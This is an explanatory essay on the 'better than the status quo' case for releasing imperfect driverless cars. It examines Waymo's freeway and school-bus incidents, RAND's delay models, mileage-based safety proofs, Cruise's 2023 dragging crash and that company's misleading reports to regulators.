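# Should imperfect navigation and safety systems be withheld? The "better than the status quo" argument and its limits

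## What is the "better than the status quo" argument?

Automated systems that drive cars, plan routes, warn pilots or answer medical questions all make mistakes, and some of those mistakes injure people. Developers who release such systems anyway often argue that fewer people get hurt with the system than before it existed, and that waiting for a flawless version only prolongs the old harm. The debate over driverless cars has produced the most explicit versions of this argument.

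In late July 2026, Waymo, which runs driverless taxis in American cities, had to make this kind of release decision. It had opened freeway rides to the public in November 2025 and stopped them in May 2026, after several of its cars drove into stretches of freeway closed by road crews. *Waymos Set to Return to SF Freeways Following Mishaps, Recall* (Barmann, 2026) includes a post by one passenger, who wrote that the car "blasted through cones" and sped away from the police. Waymo recalled the software on 3,871 vehicles, changed how its cars handle road closures, and returned to the freeways, as Holt reported in *Waymos are starting to run on freeways again* (2026).

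On 5 November, three Waymos drove into a construction closure on US Route 101 near Burlingame. The next day, another tried to pass highway patrol cars that were holding back traffic on Interstate 280. California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) then barred the company's driverless cars from every freeway in the state, calling their freeway driving an "imminent hazard to public safety". The DMV cited "recurring incursions" into active work zones despite an earlier restriction and corrective actions after the May incidents (Popa, 2026, *California bans Waymo from freeways after work zone incursions*). Waymo replied that the Route 101 encounters caused no injuries or collisions. It could also point to 82% fewer injury crashes than comparable human drivers (Sataua, 2026, *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans*).

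The crash figures and the order are compatible, because a fleet can crash far less often overall than human drivers and still keep making one dangerous mistake. So it matters exactly what the argument claims.

### The premises

Spelled out, the argument runs like this:

1. People are suffering harm now from the activity that the system would replace.
2. The system harms fewer people than that activity does.
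3. The system will still make errors, but nobody can predict which of them will matter.
4. Therefore delay costs more than release.

Defenders of a release tend to combine separate claims that each need their own evidence. Crash statistics can in principle settle whether the system does less harm on average. But statistics comparing Waymo with human drivers are little help in determining whether a better alternative is available. In July, besides driving everywhere or leaving the roads to humans, Waymo could have stayed on surface streets, as it had since May and has again since November, carrying more than half a million trips a week. If that option was safer than returning to the freeways, the low average harm was a reason to keep the taxis running, but not to put them back on Route 101.

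Not knowing which mistakes matter is a separate issue, because it concerns what the developer knew. A Waymo once sank into wet concrete that its software had registered as drivable road, and perhaps nobody would have thought to test for that. But by November 2026 the developer would have known to test for construction closures, because there had been a recall over them five months earlier.

The information scientist Nidhi Kalra gave an early statement of the argument in RAND's *With Driverless Cars, How Safe Is Safe Enough?* (2016), and it was more careful than many later ones. Kalra warned that waiting for perfect cars would let the perfect be the enemy of the good, and thought it sensible to allow driverless cars once they were safer than the average human driver. But Kalra added that the cars should not "create new risks", a condition people tend to leave out when they repeat the argument.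 Kalra also wrote that it might be impossible to gauge safety accurately until a great many of the cars were on the road. That uncertainty is about how often the cars will crash, and it doesn't support the stronger claim that no one can foresee what kinds of errors they will make. A company can be unsure of its death rate per hundred million miles and still know that its cars misread traffic cones.

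### Human driving as a placebo

The best-known recent version of the argument comes from Jonathan Slotkin, a neurosurgeon at the Geisinger health system in Pennsylvania, who called driverless cars a "public health breakthrough" in a December 2025 New York Times essay. His central comparison was with clinical trials, which researchers stop early when patients suffer unexpected harm, but also when the treatment works so well that it would be "unethical to continue giving anyone a placebo". Human driving is the placebo in this comparison, and a city that keeps driverless cars out is like a hospital that keeps giving patients a placebo after a trial has shown that the treatment works.

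Normally the maker of a new product must show that it is safe enough to sell. Under this comparison, if the trial is already over, the people who block the product must explain why.

Slotkin used this argument when the interviewer in NHPR's *Why one trauma doctor sees self-driving cars as a 'public health breakthrough'* asked about Waymos that had illegally passed stopped school buses. Slotkin agreed that this was serious but said "let's look at the alternative," arguing that human drivers pass school buses illegally hundreds of thousands of times a year, out of impatience, while a software update can quickly fix a robot's mistake. The comparison with human drivers is a fair point about averages, but it doesn't establish whether Waymo should have kept driving at school hours while the problem persisted. The prediction of a quick fix did not hold up well in Austin, Texas. Education Week (2026)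 reported that the violations there continued after Waymo's December recall, according to the school district, which had documented 23 of them.

In May 2026 Slotkin and the cardiologist Eric Topol took the case further in *An Open Letter from the Medical Community on America's Road Deaths*, published on the physicians' network Doximity. Eighteen other clinicians, including a former US Surgeon General, were among its first signatories. They wrote that more than 39,000 people had died on American roads in 2024 and that the safety data on driverless cars had "reached a threshold we cannot responsibly ignore". They wanted state and local governments to remove "unwarranted regulatory barriers" and named New York, Massachusetts, Washington, Minnesota and Washington, D.C. as places that had blocked the cars or were trying to.

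The letter is milder than the placebo comparison. Its signatories said driverless cars were no replacement for safer roads, speed enforcement and public transit, in effect conceding that better options exist alongside the technology. They asked for federal rules requiring every operator to report crashes per mile and by location, with independent audits checked against police and insurance records. They had good reason to ask, because the main study they cited relies on Waymo's data and has Waymo employees as authors, as Axios pointed out in *Doctors rally behind autonomous vehicles as public health issue*. Slotkin told Axios that neither organiser is paid for the advocacy or has a financial interest in a driverless-car company. The doctors did not claim that the cars' remaining errors are impossible to foresee, and their case rests almost entirely on the second premise.

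Some supporters go further than the letter. Blake Madden, writing in the health-care newsletter Hospitalogy (2026), concluded that the burden of proof now falls on "the people preventing deployment". Daniel Kraft, a physician who signed the letter, told Madden that Congress should create a safety board for transport like the ones that oversee drug trials. The board could end the "human-driver placebo arm" once the benefit of driverless cars was overwhelming, and could also stop unsafe trials of them.

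### The drug trial as an objection

Opponents use the same comparison to reach the opposite conclusion. In *AI vs. Human Drivers*, the security technologist Bruce Schneier set Slotkin's essay beside a passage by either Bishop or Seiberth, who together wrote *Driving Intelligence* (2026), a book on the industry. The writer found it odd that companies keep testing driverless cars on public roads after deaths and injuries, when a drug trial with so many deaths would surely have been halted. A company testing a cancer drug, the writer added, cannot get around the rules by arguing that "people would die from cancer anyway". Schneier called both arguments compelling.

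The objection predates the book. After a test car killed a pedestrian, Elaine Herzberg, in Arizona, the journalist Aarian Marshall wrote in *The Lose-Lose Ethics of Testing Self-Driving Cars in Public* (2018) that society had found "an agreeable balance" for experimental drugs between risking lives today and saving them tomorrow, and should find one for cars. Health professionals were prominent among those urging caution at the time. Streetsblog NYC reported in *Congress Can't Let Self-Driving Car Makers Treat People as Guinea Pigs* (2018) that dozens of groups, including the American Public Health Association and the Emergency Nurses Association, backed a letter pressing the Senate for stronger protections in a bill on driverless cars.

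Deaths alone do not end a drug trial. As a commenter called Gorgasal pointed out on Schneier's post, people die in cancer trials all the time, and the trial stops, roughly speaking, when more of them die in the treated group than in the control group. Researchers can learn very little from a count of deaths among patients on the drug without another count to compare it with, and the same is true of a count of deaths involving driverless cars.

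But Gorgasal's rule doesn't cover every reason to stop a trial. A new and alarming kind of injury can be enough, well before anyone knows the final totals. Slotkin's own essay mentions stopping for unexpected harm, and another of Schneier's readers recalled a British trial that the organisers halted at once when about half a dozen healthy young men went into organ failure soon after their injections. The organisers didn't need to wait for a running total, because healthy volunteers do not normally go into organ failure.

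Slotkin is right that withholding a treatment that works also has victims, and that doctors take them seriously. The opponents are right that a trial involves more than comparing totals. People in a trial have agreed to take part. A Waymo passenger has in some sense agreed too, but the road worker behind the cones has not. That worker never agreed to share the road with drunk drivers either, so the lack of consent also counts against human driving. A trial also has a proper control group. Researchers usually assign patients at random so that the groups differ only in the treatment, whereas Waymo compares its cars with a statistical estimate of how humans drive in the same places. flyingpenguin's *Waymo is Murder*, a hostile and often overheated blog post, makes this complaint and a better one, that the same software fault can be in every car in a fleet at once, while human errors are scattered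 and varied.

Finally, a trial has a stopping rule, which researchers write down before they start and someone other than the manufacturer usually applies. Kraft's proposal is an admission that American roads have nothing equivalent. The DMV's November order is perhaps the nearest thing, though the department acted after the event and without a published threshold for work-zone incursions.

### The terms of the comparison

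The status quo baseline is the harm that would occur without the system, which people then compare with the harm the system does. Slotkin uses today's human drivers as the baseline. Conner (2026), in *Driverless Cars Could Save Tens of Thousands of Lives*, would rather hold driverless cars to the standard of commercial aviation, where passenger deaths are close to zero a year, compared with about 40,000 deaths on the roads. The choice matters because a car that is easily safer than human drivers may still fall short of the aviation standard.

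Positive risk balance requires that a system cause no more total harm than the human activity it replaces. Because only the total counts, a system can meet this condition while introducing a danger that did not exist before. Kalra's extra condition would rule that out.

The operating domain is the set of roads, weather, users or tasks for which a developer or regulator has cleared a system. Waymo's domain in California included freeways before November but no longer does. A domain can also be limited to certain hours. In November 2025, Austin ISD, the city's school district, demanded that Waymo stop driving during school bus hours.

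A system's fallback is what it does when it declines to act, such as stopping, handing over to a person or offering another route. When a power cut darkened traffic signals across a third of San Francisco in December 2025, some Waymos stopped at the dark junctions and sent remote staff requests for confirmation faster than the staff could clear them. The cars blocked traffic, but none crashed, according to Slotkin's *Why We Demand Perfect Machines Yet Tolerate Human Carnage*, a follow-up essay of July 2026. Fallbacks can also go wrong. In 2023 a car from Cruise, then a rival of Waymo, ran over a woman whom a hit-and-run driver had thrown into its path. It then dragged her about 20 feet because it was programmed to pull over after a collision. Handing over to a person can fail too. In January 2026 a remote worker in Michigan answered "No" to a prompt from a Waymo in Austin, and the car drove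 past a school bus whose stop arms were still out. The NTSB, the federal agency that investigates transport accidents, found that six vehicles in all had passed that bus, which gives some support to Slotkin's point about human drivers.

A known failure is a kind of dangerous error that the developer has seen, has heard about from others or could readily have predicted. Passing school buses became a known failure for Waymo by October 2025, when the Austin school district's lawyer wrote to the company about it. A developer who has updated the software may sincerely believe that the failure is gone, but can't be sure until someone tests the repair under the conditions that caused it. Austin ISD counted five more violations after Waymo wrote to assure it that updates were in place.

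### Release, restrict, warn, withhold

Developers have at least two choices besides releasing a system or keeping it back, though people often argue as if those were the only two. Developers can also combine these other choices.

Release means letting the system run across the whole domain it was built for and dealing with errors as they appear. Waymo was still expanding in August 2026, when it gained approval to operate in Sacramento and San Diego, according to CBS News' *Waymo approved to start rides in Sacramento, San Diego*.

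A restriction shrinks the operating domain around a known failure and leaves the rest unchanged, as California did with freeways. Austin's school district asked Waymo for a narrower restriction, covering a few hours a day, and a federal official asked in an email whether the company would comply (Topka, 2025, *School Bus Follow Up Austin*). Waymo disagreed with the district's assessment of the risk and, in the words of the district's police chief, "respectfully declined to stop operating" (WSMV, 2025, *Self-driving Waymo vehicles repeatedly passed stopped school buses, officials say*). Restriction has a downside, since some of the trips that Waymo gives up will go to human drivers. But that downside is limited to the restricted hours or roads, so the harm that the fleet prevents elsewhere is not a reason to reject the restriction.

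A developer can keep the system running and warn users where it may be wrong. Bryan Reimer, who studies automated vehicles at MIT, told Sataua that companies would earn more trust by being open about their cars' limitations, because passengers expect the technology to work perfectly and should not. Such a warning helps people who receive it and can act on it, but it does much less for others, such as a child crossing in front of a school bus.

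Withholding a system from use prevents its errors but also gives up its benefits. California came close to this when it suspended Cruise's driverless permits after the 2023 crash. General Motors, which owned Cruise, later wound the company down. By contrast, regulators kept airbags in cars even though early models sometimes killed children and small adults who sat close to the dashboard. They let manufacturers make the airbags inflate with less force.

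In mid-November 2026, Waymo operated driverless cars on surface streets, carried no passengers on freeways in any city, and continued freeway testing with a specialist behind the wheel.

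## Does waiting for a safer system cost lives?

When a city or a company keeps driverless cars off a road, people drive there instead, and some of them crash. In 2017 Kalra and David Groves, a colleague at RAND, built a model to estimate how many deaths such delays could cause over several decades. Their work is the fullest argument against waiting.

### The RAND model

Kalra and Groves (2017), in *RAND Model of Automated Vehicle Safety (MAVS)*, describe a fairly simple model that calculates the number of road deaths each year with and without driverless cars. The user chooses the assumptions: how much Americans would drive without driverless cars, how the safety of ordinary cars will change, when driverless cars go on sale and how fast they spread, how much extra driving they cause, how safe they are at first and later, and how far owners can upgrade them. Kalra and Groves state that the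 model does not predict any of these inputs.

*The Enemy of Good* used a model of 500 possible futures to compare releasing self-driving cars when they are 10% safer than the average human driver with waiting until they are 75% or 90% safer. Over 15 years, early release saved more lives in nearly all conditions, according to the passages quoted in Canadian Underwriter's *Introducing autonomous vehicles sooner could save "hundreds of thousands" of lives*. Over the longer term, waiting led to about the same number of deaths at best, and to more than half a million additional deaths at worst.

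RAND's article for general readers, *Why Waiting for Perfect Autonomous Vehicles May Cost Lives* (2017), compares two of these futures. In one, Americans can buy driverless cars in 2020 that are 10% safer than the average human driver. By 2035 the cars are about 90% safer than today's drivers, by 2060 they account for 80% of miles travelled, and by 2070 they have saved 1.1 million lives. In the other, regulators insist on near perfection, so the cars arrive in 2040. Buyers trust them more, and the cars reach the 80% mark in 30 years instead of 40, but by 2070 they have saved only 580,000 lives.

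RAND disclosed that Kalra's spouse was then president of Nuro, a driverless-vehicle start-up, and had earlier worked on Google's driverless car. It said neither the spouse nor those companies had influenced the work. In any case, readers can check the main result themselves.

### Where the extra half a million lives come from

It is tempting to conclude that a car 10% safer than a human driver saves an enormous number of people. It doesn't. The lives saved in a year are roughly the number of road deaths, times the share of driving that the cars do, times how much safer they are. With 40,000 deaths a year, a 5% share of driving and a 10% improvement, that gives:

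40,000 × 0.05 × 0.10 = 200 lives a year

At 200 lives a year, the cars would save 4,000 people over 20 years, which is less than 1% of the gap between RAND's two scenarios. If they did 80% of the driving and were 90% safer, they would save 28,800 lives a year by the same formula.

A hand calculation can approximate the scenarios by holding road deaths without the cars at 40,000 a year and letting adoption and safety rise in straight lines. The totals are lower than RAND's, partly because RAND assumes those deaths grow, but early release still saves nearly twice as many lives as waiting. The last two rows of this table change the assumptions.

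| Release | What happens afterwards | Lives saved by 2070 |
|---|---|---|
| 2020, 10% safer | 90% safer by 2035, 80% of driving by 2060 | 840,000 |
| 2040, 90% safer | 80% of driving by 2070 | 430,000 |
| 2020, 10% safer | No further improvement, 80% of driving by 2060 | 96,000 |
| 2025, 90% safer | 80% of driving by 2055 | 860,000 |

About 70% of the gap between the first two rows arises after 2040, when the cars are equally safe in both. By then, the cars released in 2020 do 40% of the driving, while those in the later-release scenario are just going on sale. So most of the benefit of early release comes from this head start in adoption, and very little from the 10% safety advantage on the day of release.

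Releasing the cars early saves more lives than waiting only if they improve after release. If they stayed 10% safer forever, releasing them in 2020 would save less than a quarter as many lives as waiting until 2040 for the better ones.

The last row describes a short wait, in which developers make the cars 90% safer in five years using small test fleets and buyers then adopt them at the faster pace of RAND's late scenario. Waiting would then cause no additional deaths. If adoption took 40 years instead of 30, however, the total would fall to 720,000, so even this wait would cause many additional deaths. Kalra and Groves wrote in *The Enemy of Good* that waiting could match early release if the cars improved rapidly without widespread deployment, but they thought this implausible, and much of their case depends on that judgment.

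### Do the cars have to be everywhere to improve?

RAND based the judgment on the premise that driving software improves with exposure to new roads, weather and situations. In 2017 developers had only small fleets with trained safety drivers, so they were accumulating miles slowly.

Brad Templeton, a writer and consultant on driverless cars, makes an extreme version of this argument in *The utilitarian math overwhelming says we should be aggressive in robocar development*, an essay written after an Uber test car killed Elaine Herzberg. A car that killed someone every million miles, 80 times the human rate, would kill 100 people in its first 100 million miles. If those miles bring forward by one year the day when mature cars take over a trillion miles of driving, about 2,000 people die over that trillion miles instead of 12,500. By this reckoning, even reckless testing saves many more lives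 than it takes, as long as it makes mature cars arrive sooner.

But Templeton wrote that sending cars out without safety drivers was very risky, and that well-funded companies could afford to employ them. Safety drivers probably also speed up development, because they record the car's mistakes. If that is right, a company can do much of its learning on public roads before it releases anything.

Simulation also helps, but Templeton expected it to remain less effective than real roads. MITRE's *Transportation safety of highly automated vehicles from design to deployment* (2021) called simulated miles very useful for development but not necessarily proof of safety. Engineers can simulate a closed lane as often as they like, but they are less likely to simulate something like Waymo's wet concrete, because somebody has to think of it first.

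Templeton also suggested that each step in competence takes about ten times as many miles as the last, perhaps 100,000 miles for a fairly competent car, then a million, then 10 million. This supports both sides, because a small fleet can make the big early gains, but finding the rare errors that remain takes far more driving.

Events since then favour the small fleet, because Waymo has roughly achieved what RAND thought implausible, rapid improvement without widespread deployment. In RAND's early scenario, cars become 90% safer in 2035, after 15 years of sales to the public. By July 2026, Waymo's cars had driven more than 220 million miles with 94% fewer crashes causing serious injury than human drivers on the same roads, according to company figures that Slotkin cites. The fleet still had only about 4,000 cars that October (Dimauro, 2026, *Waymo plans to quintuple its fleet*).

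The comparison is inexact because RAND modelled deaths across all American driving, while Waymo's figure covers serious injuries in the places where it chose to operate. Most of those miles were also driven with the public on board or nearby, so people were exposed to the system while Waymo was still improving it. But Waymo learned from a tiny share of the country's traffic, which weakens the claim that millions of barely better cars must be on the road before good ones can exist.

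### Extra travel and better human drivers

Driverless cars may also add to traffic. If a car is 10% safer per mile but causes people to travel 11% more miles, the benefit is gone. RAND's model lets the user include this effect, which matters most in the early years, when the safety advantage is small.

Nearly half of Waymo's miles in California carry no passenger, according to *Waymo's California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up* (Hubbard, 2026), so its cars drive almost two miles for each mile a passenger travels. If the passenger would otherwise have driven, a robotaxi only 10% safer per mile would crash about 1.8 times as often per trip as the passenger's own car. A robotaxi with Waymo's 94% advantage would still have 88% fewer serious crashes per trip. The comparison is a little harsh on robotaxis, because human taxi drivers also drive around empty and an empty car has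 no passenger to hurt, but it shows how little protection a 10% margin gives.

The status quo can also get safer. Carmakers keep adding features such as automatic braking to human-driven cars, and *Examining the Safety Benefits of Partial Vehicle Automation Technologies* (Naumann, Kreuger and colleagues, 2023) looks at what partial automation could contribute. If such features cut the human death rate by 30%, a driverless car 90% safer than today's drivers would save a third fewer lives than it would at today's death rate. A driverless car that stayed only 10% safer than today's drivers would then be more dangerous than human drivers.

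This doesn't refute Kalra and Groves, because they varied the safety of ordinary cars across their 500 futures. So far, American road deaths have not fallen either. RAND put them at more than 37,000 in 2016, and the 2024 figure was above 39,000.

### Backlash

Users of RAND's model set the cars' safety and the speed of their adoption separately, so a terrible crash doesn't slow adoption unless the user decides that it should. Kalra told RAND's writers that a backlash against even a relatively safe car could "grind the industry to a halt" and might lead to the greatest loss of life of all. Kalra thought the right threshold was "probably somewhere in between" cars that are just better than average and cars that are nearly perfect.

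The arithmetic supports a much more moderate position than the headline numbers suggest. Each year of delay in adoption eventually leads to about 28,800 more deaths, whether a cautious regulator or an angry public causes the delay. So a one-year wait is worth it if it lowers the chance of a five-year halt by more than 20 percentage points. A 20-year wait is very hard to justify this way, because a five-year halt would lead to fewer deaths even if it were certain to happen.

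Some crashes provoke the public more than others. *When is using AI the rational choice?* (2025) discusses "freak" robotaxi accidents, which people believe would not have happened with a human at the wheel, and gives Cruise's accident as an example. Robotaxi companies can respond by having almost no accidents, or by publicising crashes that a robotaxi would have avoided.

### Cruise

On 2 October 2023, a Cruise robotaxi in San Francisco ran over a woman and stopped. About a twentieth of a second later, it started to pull over, dragging her underneath. *Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash* (Koopman, 2024) reconstructs the sequence from reports that Cruise commissioned. The software had mistaken the collision for a side impact, so it followed its usual fallback of moving out of traffic. The car might have continued for up to 100 feet if it had not detected a slipping wheel.

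Before that night, Cruise's cars had driven more than five million miles without injuring a pedestrian. The company's chief executive called the crash an "extremely rare event", pointed to the overall safety record and kept the fleet running. This was the "better than the status quo" argument, made when it was least helpful. The record was some evidence of how often Cruise's cars hit people, but not of whether the next car to run someone over would also drive off with the person trapped beneath it.

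Cruise then made things much worse by not being fully open about the dragging. More than 100 employees knew about it by the next morning, according to a report by the law firm Quinn Emanuel that Cruise (2024) filed with a state regulator. Staff discussed it that day with San Francisco's transport, police and fire departments, but did not point it out when they briefed the mayor's office, the DMV and federal regulators. They planned to play a 45-second video and let it "speak for itself", but in three of the meetings a poor internet connection probably kept officials from seeing it properly. Cruise also gave journalists a video that left out the dragging.

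The California DMV (2023) said the footage it saw ended at the first stop, and that it learned of the second movement from another agency. Quinn Emanuel could not establish which video Cruise had played. Cruise sent the full video to the federal regulator, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), on 3 October, but its required one-day and ten-day reports both left out the dragging. The first report to describe it came on 3 November, according to NHTSA's *Consent Order*, which imposed a $1.5 million penalty.

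Quinn Emanuel, a law firm representing Cruise and General Motors, concluded that the evidence did not establish an intent to mislead. The legal scholar Bryant Walker Smith found that the firm's report documented Cruise's exchanges with regulators at length but did not cover GM's internal discussions (Smith, 2024). In November 2024, however, Cruise admitted to a federal criminal charge of giving NHTSA a false record with intent to impede, obstruct or influence its investigation. It agreed to pay $500,000 and accept three years of conditions in exchange for a deferred prosecution (U.S. Attorney's Office, *Cruise Admits To Submitting A False Report To Influence A Federal Investigation*).

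The California DMV suspended Cruise's driverless permits on the grounds that its vehicles were unsafe and that it had misrepresented safety information (*DMV Statement on Cruise LLC Suspension*, 24 October 2023). Within days, Cruise grounded its driverless cars everywhere (Hull and Welch, 2023, *GM's Cruise grounds its entire fleet of driverless vehicles*). The chief executive resigned, and the company cut 24% of its staff. Koopman argues that the failure to disclose the dragging, more than the crash itself, was the main reason operations had to shut down.

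GM stopped funding Cruise's robotaxis in December 2024. GM (2024) blamed the time and money needed to expand and an increasingly competitive market, and did not mention the crash. KQED's *After Losing Billions, GM Ends Effort to Develop Cruise Robotaxis* reported the decision alongside the collision and the lost permits. Business pressures and the crash could both have contributed, since Cruise was already expensive before October 2023 and a year without its main market probably made its position worse.

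Koopman thinks Cruise took the safety drivers out of its cars too early, after ample warning. Its cars had repeatedly obstructed emergency crews, and one had collided with a fire truck that August, after which the DMV asked the company to scale back. A person at the wheel could have prevented the dragging, and the cars would still have driven the same miles. Keeping the safety drivers would have meant paying their wages and giving up some publicity, but Cruise would have learned nearly as much.

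### RAND's scenarios in 2026

The backlash ended Cruise, but not the industry. Waymo had opened to riders in 14 cities by September 2026 (Compton, 2026, *Waymo expands driverless robotaxi service to 3 major US cities*). Dimauro reported that Waymo plans to have 20,000 cars by the end of 2027, and Stumpf's *Waymo Plans To Have 20,000 Cars By The End Of 2027* adds an interim target of 8,000 by the end of 2026. Kalra's worst fear has not come true so far, though in the meantime not everyone who lost access to Cruise's cars got access to Waymo's.

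Adoption, however, is far behind RAND's early scenario. Human drivers cover about 3.2 trillion miles a year and kill about 40,000 people, or one every 80 million miles. Waymo had driven 220 million miles in total by July 2026, less than 0.01% of one year's traffic. At the national average, human drivers would have killed about three people over that distance, so even a perfect fleet could hardly have saved more lives than that, although it could have prevented many more injuries.

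If self-driving cars had grown steadily from a 2020 release to 80% of driving in 2060, as in RAND's scenario, they would account for 12% of driving by now. RAND expected a slower start, with most buyers sceptical at first, but the actual start has been slower still. Safety thresholds are only part of the explanation. As doctors pointed out in an open letter on road deaths, some states and cities keep the cars out, but Waymo also needs to borrow billions of dollars to build its fleet, and GM gave up largely because of the expense. Even if every regulator had accepted "10% safer" in 2020, the cars would still have been expensive and scarce.

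The same numbers can be used to estimate the effect of California's November freeway ban. While it lasts, some of Waymo's passengers will travel with human drivers on those roads, but over a few months this will probably lead to less than one additional expected death. The ban could lead to many more deaths if it slowed adoption or learning for years. Waymo is continuing its supervised freeway tests, so at least the learning has not stopped.

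## How can anyone tell that a system is better than what it replaces?

Deciding whether to release self-driving cars early or wait requires knowing how safe they are, and it takes a great deal of driving to learn how often they have fatal crashes. Crashes in the United States kill about 1.2 people per 100 million miles driven, so a developer can go years without a death and still not know whether its cars are better than human drivers at avoiding one.

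### How many miles are enough?

Kalra and Susan Paddock, in *Driving to Safety* (2016), worked out how far driverless cars would have to go to prove themselves. Their simplest case is a fleet that never has the failure in question. If the cars really kill people at a rate of r per mile, the chance of driving n miles without a death is about e^(−rn). Once that chance falls below 5%, a clean record would be a surprising piece of luck, so the developer can say with 95% confidence that the true rate is lower than r. Solving for n gives:

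n = −ln(0.05) / r ≈ 3 / r

In 2013, the year Kalra and Paddock used, the human rate was 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles:

2.996 / 0.0000000109 ≈ 275 million miles

A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 mph would need 12.5 years to cover that distance. Injury rates can be judged much sooner because injuries are about 70 times as common as deaths. At 77 reported injuries per 100 million miles, the same formula gives 3.9 million miles, which the same fleet could drive in about two months.

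These distances are minimums because they assume no failures, and real cars do fail. By the same method, one death during the test raises the requirement from 275 million miles to about 435 million, and a second raises it to about 580 million. A small improvement takes even more driving to prove. Kalra and Paddock calculated that a developer would need 11 billion miles, or about 500 years with the same hundred cars, to have a good chance of showing that its cars cause 20% fewer deaths than human drivers.

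They concluded that test driving alone cannot establish safety before release. They recommended simulation and other tests, pilot programmes, and rules that regulators revise as evidence comes in. So a developer who says before release that its system will kill fewer people than human drivers is making a forecast. It may be a good forecast, but the crash statistics that could confirm it will only be available after release.

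### Waymo's record on city streets

Waymo is the one company with enough public data for a serious comparison. Its cars had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver by the end of June 2026. Waymo publishes the crash rates and the human benchmarks, from which it is easy to work out approximate numbers of crashes:

| Type of crash | Expected with human drivers | Waymo | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
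| Any injury | 1,024 | 183 | 82% |
| Serious injury or death | 58 | 3 | 95% |
| Airbag deployed in any vehicle | 437 | 80 | 82% |
| Injury, with a pedestrian | 93 | 7 | 93% |
| Injury, with a cyclist | 65 | 9 | 86% |

Waymo counts every crash regardless of fault. Its reductions relative to human drivers are far too large to be chance, but they vary by type of crash and by city. Injury crashes between vehicles at intersections are 96% lower, while rear-end crashes, which make up nearly half of Waymo's injury crashes, are only 48% lower. The reductions range from 65% in Los Angeles to 90% in San Francisco. This is partly because the human injury-crash rate is 2.7 times as high in San Francisco as in Los Angeles, while Waymo's own rate differs much less between the two.

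The comparison leaves out freeways, where Waymo says it has driven too few miles for a separate analysis. Its 82% figure therefore applies to surface streets and provides very little evidence of how safely the cars drive on freeways. Analysts have pointed out that the comparison is also limited because the cars drive only on urban roads that Waymo has already mapped (Quartz, 2026).

### Building the human benchmark

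Waymo takes human crashes from police reports and human mileage from state records. It counts only passenger vehicles in the counties where its cars operate, on the kinds of road they use. It then makes two adjustments.

The first correction is for crashes that nobody reports. Waymo has to report even minor contact to federal regulators, while human drivers often don't call the police. Federal researchers estimate that 32% of injury crashes go unreported, so Waymo raises the human injury rate to account for them. That estimate is national and may not be accurate for every city. But without the correction, the reduction in injury crashes would still be about 74%, and the airbag figures don't use it.

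The second adjustment is for where in a city the cars drive. Busy districts have more crashes per mile, and a taxi fleet spends much of its time in them. *Building Scientific Consensus on the Crash Safety Performance of Automated Driving Systems*, by Scanlon, Kusano and colleagues, all of whom work at Waymo, reports that the company's commercial launch in San Francisco moved its driving into areas where the expected human crash rate was over 30% higher than the county average. Comparing the cars with that average would have understated their safety relative to human drivers after the launch, and overstated it during early testing, when they kept to quieter areas.

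Waymo still can't adjust the benchmark for time of day, because the mileage data are annual averages. Crashes are more common late at night, and Waymo says its fleet does about four times as large a share of its driving overnight as the average person, according to the trade publication Autonomous Vehicle International. That probably makes the benchmark too low and Waymo's result look slightly worse than it should.

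Empty cars bias the result the other way. Koopman told David Zipper (2026), in *We Still Don't Know if Robotaxis Are Safer Than Human Drivers*, that robotaxis should do only a third as much harm to their occupants as ordinary taxis, simply because they carry fewer people. Waymo answers that airbags deploy whether or not anyone is inside, and crashes that deploy them are down by 82% too. This is a good answer, and the figures for pedestrians and cyclists support it, since an empty back seat doesn't make them any safer.

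Waymo's comparison also leaves out crashes that a Waymo may have helped cause without any contact, because police data don't list vehicles that weren't hit. Understanding AI's *Human drivers keep crashing into Waymos*, an outside review of 78 crashes, describes an SUV that tried to drive around a Waymo on a freeway and collided with a pickup truck, which went through a railing and fell more than 15 feet. The comparison omits this crash because it happened on a freeway, but if the SUV never touched the Waymo, it would have been omitted on a city street too. Human drivers also cause crashes without contact, so the omission doesn't obviously favour Waymo, but nobody can measure its effect with these data.

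### What the deaths can show

By January 2026, Waymo's cars had been in two fatal crashes over about 127 million miles, though they were not directly responsible for either. Matthew Raifman, a safety researcher at Berkeley, pointed out to Zipper that this is a higher death rate than the American average of one death per 80 million miles.

Two deaths are too few to support that comparison. By the usual statistical method, they are consistent with a true rate anywhere from about a sixth of the human rate to nearly five times the human rate. The comparison is also biased against Waymo, because the national figure counts each death once, even though several drivers are often involved, while Waymo's figure includes every fatal crash involving one of its cars. Raifman and Waymo both agree that the company's cars have not driven enough to draw clear conclusions.

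Koopman estimates that a clear comparison will take about 2 billion miles of driving. Waymo's *From the road* (2026) reports that the fleet drives more than 4 million miles a week. At that pace, the fleet would need about eight more years to reach 2 billion miles, or much less time if it grows as planned.

Waymo counts deaths and serious injuries together. Zipper objects that data on serious injuries are more likely to be missing, and with only about three such crashes, a few missing ones would matter. Waymo relies on police reports to classify these crashes and marks a case "unknown" when it can't get the report in time. But even if three more crashes belonged in this category, the reduction would still be about 90%. Cars with so few serious crashes probably also kill fewer people, but this is an inference.

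### Outside analysts and insurers

The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research group that American insurers fund, compared about 50 million driverless miles with 222 billion human miles in the same places. Its study, *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people*, found that Waymo's rate of police-reportable crashes was 68% lower. The researchers had to judge which of the companies' 736 reported crashes were serious enough for police to record, and chose 22% of them. Their reduction is smaller than Waymo's but compatible with it, because they counted many crashes that injured nobody and used fewer, earlier miles.

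Insurance claims offer another check, since they do not depend on police reports. Waymo and the reinsurer Swiss Re studied 25 million miles driven by Waymo's cars and found 88% fewer property damage claims and 92% fewer bodily injury claims than with human drivers.

Experts still disagree about how conclusive this is. Henry Liu, an engineering professor at the University of Michigan, told Zipper that the numbers look promising but that there has been no "unbiased, transparent analysis", and asked for raw data and controlled experiments. Carol Flannagan, a research professor at the same university, said in Waymo's June announcement that the company now drives enough for direct comparisons, and that the consistency across cities strengthens the conclusions.

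Flannagan has the better case on average injury rates. Waymo lets anyone download its crash list and mileage, and three kinds of evidence support the same conclusion. But Liu is right that the company supplies the essential data. Federal rules require operators to report crashes but not miles, and as of December 2025, Scanlon and colleagues knew of no operator except Waymo that had released both. The reliability of the crash reports also depends on the company that writes them, as Cruise demonstrated.

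Missy Cummings, who directs a robotics centre at George Mason University, points out that Waymo's cars can ask remote staff for help, and outsiders don't know how often that help prevents a crash. The crash figures therefore describe the cars and the staff together, and may not hold for a larger fleet with fewer staff per car.

### Better than which alternative?

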